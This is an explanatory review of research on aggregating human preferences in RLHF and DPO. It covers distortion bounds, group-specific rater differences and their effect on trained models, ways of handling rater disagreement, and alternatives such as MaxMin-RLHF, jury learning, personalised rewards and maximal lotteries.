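Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far a trained model can fall short of the best achievable average value for users. In their analysis, each user values every reply between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies according to an individual Bradley–Terry model. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the achievable average value.

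The answer depends on how sharply people's choices follow their values. Call this sharpness k, so that a user picks reply x over reply y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where u is the value they place on a reply. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

once there are many possible replies. Without a penalty for leaving the base model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

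| Sharpness k | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable worst-case distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

The loss is unavoidable because a very strong preference affects a vote little more than a fairly strong one. With k = 5, suppose about 9% of users value one special reply at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 91% of users value the special reply at 0 and each of the rest at 0.04. Every comparison then splits 50/50, although the special reply is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other. A method that uses only these votes can find the special reply only by luck.

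RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to the base model. In one example, k = 10 and there are three replies, A, B and C. One percent of users value B at 1 and A and C at 0, while 99% value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Raters see C about 100 times as often as A or B, so the scores of A and B depend mostly on how often each beats C. A wins about 0.5% of those comparisons and B about 1%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 72% of users would choose A over B in a direct comparison.

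If the base model almost never writes C, the penalty stops training from making C common. The trained model then produces mostly A or B, and it produces B more often, although B's average value is about a tenth of A's. This failure requires a large mismatch between the outputs that raters judge and those the base model writes. Developers can reduce the mismatch by sampling candidates from the model they are training. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the two match.

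All these bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show how much value real models lose. They also treat a value of 1 for one person as equal to a value of 1 for another, which preference labels can't establish.

### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues tested with real raters whether differences between groups persist after training. Their 1,095 participants included 563 people in the United States and 525 in Germany. The prompts all concerned gender, and many came from collections meant to provoke harmful or biased answers. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model generated the replies, and was sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, as someone who believes in patriarchy, or with empathy. Participants rated five qualities of each reply on a five-point scale, giving 27,375 ratings.

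The table shows the odds ratios from the regressions. A value above 1 means the first group gave higher ratings, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Toxicity | Stereotypical bias | Sensitivity | Emotional awareness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.82* | 0.79* | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.28* | 1.27* | 1.00 |
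| Black and white raters | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.58* | 1.44* | 1.11 |
| Germans and Americans | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

An odds ratio of 1.44 would raise a 50% chance of a score above some cutoff to about 59%. People aged 51 to 60 also found replies less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did (odds ratio 0.59). The regressions produced 70 such estimates, and seven were significant, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The results for stereotypical bias, Black raters' sensitivity scores and helpfulness were strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but the political differences are less certain.

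Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. GPT-4o-mini rated the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked each answer as emotionally aware or not.

| Models compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on liberals' ratings, minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
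| Trained on white raters' ratings, minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Trained on women's ratings, minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The first two differences amount to about five more answers in every 100 that GPT-4o-mini marked as emotionally aware. The effects were specific to the quality being rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's.

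As expected, women found the replies more toxic, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. More surprisingly, conservative and Black raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings got lower ones. These results are compatible because the regressions measure a group's average score, while DPO learns from which reply the group rates higher. If a group adds a point to every reply, its average rises, but its ranking of the replies stays the same and so does the training signal.

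Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers, may apply a standard of emotional awareness closer to that of white liberals, since Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models generally matched white raters best. A model trained on Black raters' ratings might then seem more emotionally aware to Black users but score lower with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers checked the scoring against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. That supports the scoring's general accuracy but doesn't test whether it fits one group's standards better. Testing that would require each group to judge both models' answers.

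The study also doesn't describe a baseline that splits the raters at random. Two models trained on different people's ratings will differ somewhat even if the people come from the same group. Only 138 Black raters took part, and they supplied about 690 ratings of emotional awareness, so a few unusual people could have influenced the result. Testing seven models doesn't solve this, because all seven learned from the same ratings. The reported p-values of 0.001 to 0.010 suggest that the differences would appear in other models trained on these data, but they don't show that other raters from the same groups would produce them. Repeated random splits would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

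In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün studied who gains from training on pooled preferences. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 preference pairs from 5,000 simulated people and found that the more educated ones gained more. The advantage was only 0.0008 on a 0-to-1 scale for each step in education. A language model both simulated the people and scored the results, so the study is very weak evidence about real users.

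### What to do when raters disagree about a reply

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues kept everyone's toxicity ratings but combined them in five ways before training. They don't report the size of each dataset, so the last column is an estimate based on the 5,475 ratings of 1,761 replies and the 85.3% of replies on which raters disagreed.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity | Approximate ratings available |
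|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 | 1,761 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | 0.039 | 260 |

The unanimous dataset would be about a twentieth the size of the full one, so its poor result may mostly reflect a lack of data. Dataset size can't easily explain why averaging did better than majority voting, since both leave one rating per reply. An average keeps some information about dissenting ratings. If three raters give 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average rounds to 2.

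Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because each reply had only about three raters. If they gave three different ratings, there was no majority, so the researchers picked one of the ratings at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than using a single rater. It might do much better with ten raters per reply or a yes-or-no question.

A fairer comparison would train on the same number of preference pairs under each method. Without that control, the experiment is good evidence against discarding every reply that raters disagree about, but weaker evidence that disagreement itself contains useful information. Ali and colleagues also found that a five-point scale reduced toxicity more than a two-point scale (0.242 compared with 0.198), but the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

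Even when all the ratings are kept, DPO fits one model to the whole pool, and a dissenting rating only weakens the majority's influence. The trained model therefore may not represent everyone who gave ratings. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini to rate how toxic the answers were, and didn't test whether dissenting raters liked them.

### Alternatives to one average

Suppose that 70% of users are secular and 30% are religious. Secular users value the secular message at 1 and the religious one at 0.4, while religious users value the secular message at 0.2 and the religious one at 0.9. The table shows how well different rules would serve these users.

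| Rule | Messages written | Value to secular users | Value to religious users | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | All secular | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Give both groups equal weight | All religious | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 38% secular, 62% religious | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Adapt to each user's group | Each group's favourite | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

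**Reweighting** is the simplest change. As in post-stratification, the developer weights the labels so that groups count in the desired proportions, which requires knowing every rater's group and setting a target share for each group. This reduces precision, as it does in post-stratification. It also still produces one model, and in the example, equal weights only change which group's preference loses.

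Chakraborty and colleagues proposed **MaxMin-RLHF** in 2024 to protect the worst-off group. It maximises the smallest of the groups' average rewards, so it needs a separate reward model for each group and enough labels to fit each one. The developer must either know raters' groups or infer them from patterns in the labels. In the example, protecting religious users lowers the overall average from 0.76 to 0.63. If the model could write a third message that both groups valued at 0.8, that message would be better for both groups than the mixture, and better for religious users than the average-maximising message.

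Preference labels alone don't show which group is worst off. The Bradley–Terry model determines only differences between scores, so the labels don't show how one group's scores compare with another's. The developer therefore has to choose a common starting point, such as each group's score for the base model's replies, and this choice can affect which group counts as worst off.

**Jury learning**, a method from Gordon and colleagues (2022), models individual raters instead of groups. A developer can then predict how a chosen panel would vote, for instance one with equal numbers of secular and religious people. Ali and colleagues cite this work as evidence that modelling individuals helps recover minority views that majority voting loses. The method requires a record of which labels came from the same person, and enough labels from each person to learn their habits. To choose a panel by religion,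 the developer also needs to know each rater's religion. Orlikowski and colleagues found that an identifying number predicts ratings much better than demographics, which supports this approach. However, storing each person's judgements reduces their privacy, and someone has to decide who sits on the jury.

**Personalised rewards** do best in the table (last row) because they don't force one answer on everyone. They need information about the user as well as the rater, such as past ratings or a stated preference. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a version that adapts to overlapping groups and learns from one comparison per person. It requires group membership data during both training and use. For a fixed level of error, the number of raters needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the pool.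 If that group makes up 1% of the pool, the method needs ten times as many raters as it would if the group made up 10%.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Averaged over runs, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mixture. This means the group got about 93% of the value of its own best fixed mixture, rather than 78%. The result is encouraging, but choosing among four coffees is much easier than training a language model. The method also helps most when group members share a favourite, which members of a demographic group often don't.

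Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no information about raters. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply, so it can flag replies on which the labels seem to conflict. They tested it on Anthropic's data, combining labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness and hiding which was which. A standard reward model scored the unsafe reply higher in 25% of 187 pairs. A version that scored replies by the low end of their predicted range did so in 13%, but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The hidden difference was the question raters answered, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects differences in their backgrounds. Scoring replies this cautiously could also make a model more conventional, because an original reply that some people love and others dislike would score lower than a bland one.

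**Maximal lotteries** also require no information about who the raters are. They use only the share of raters who prefer each output to each other output, and choose a mixture that no single output can beat on average. In the ten-rater example, A beats both alternatives, so the maximal lottery always picks A and avoids the Borda problem. Adding near-copies of C wouldn't change this. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the maximal lottery picks each with probability one third.

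Nash learning from human feedback, a version of this rule that stays close to the base model, achieves the best possible worst-case distortion in Gölz and colleagues' analysis. It is more complicated than maximising a single score because it has to model comparisons between pairs of replies and train against an opponent. It also doesn't protect minorities. With only two replies and a 60/40 split, an unrestricted maximal lottery picks the majority's choice every time, compared with 98% of the time under RLHF.

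Khalaf and colleagues show that maximal lotteries can also be sensitive to who is in the pool. In one of their examples, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, and all the margins are equally large. If English speakers cast 55% of the votes, the lottery picks model 1 every time. If they cast 45%, it picks model 1 and model 3 each 48% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues' robust version, which maximises the result for the worst-served group, reduces this sensitivity but requires knowing each voter's group. They designed it for choosing among finished models, so it would need further work before a developer could use it to train a model.
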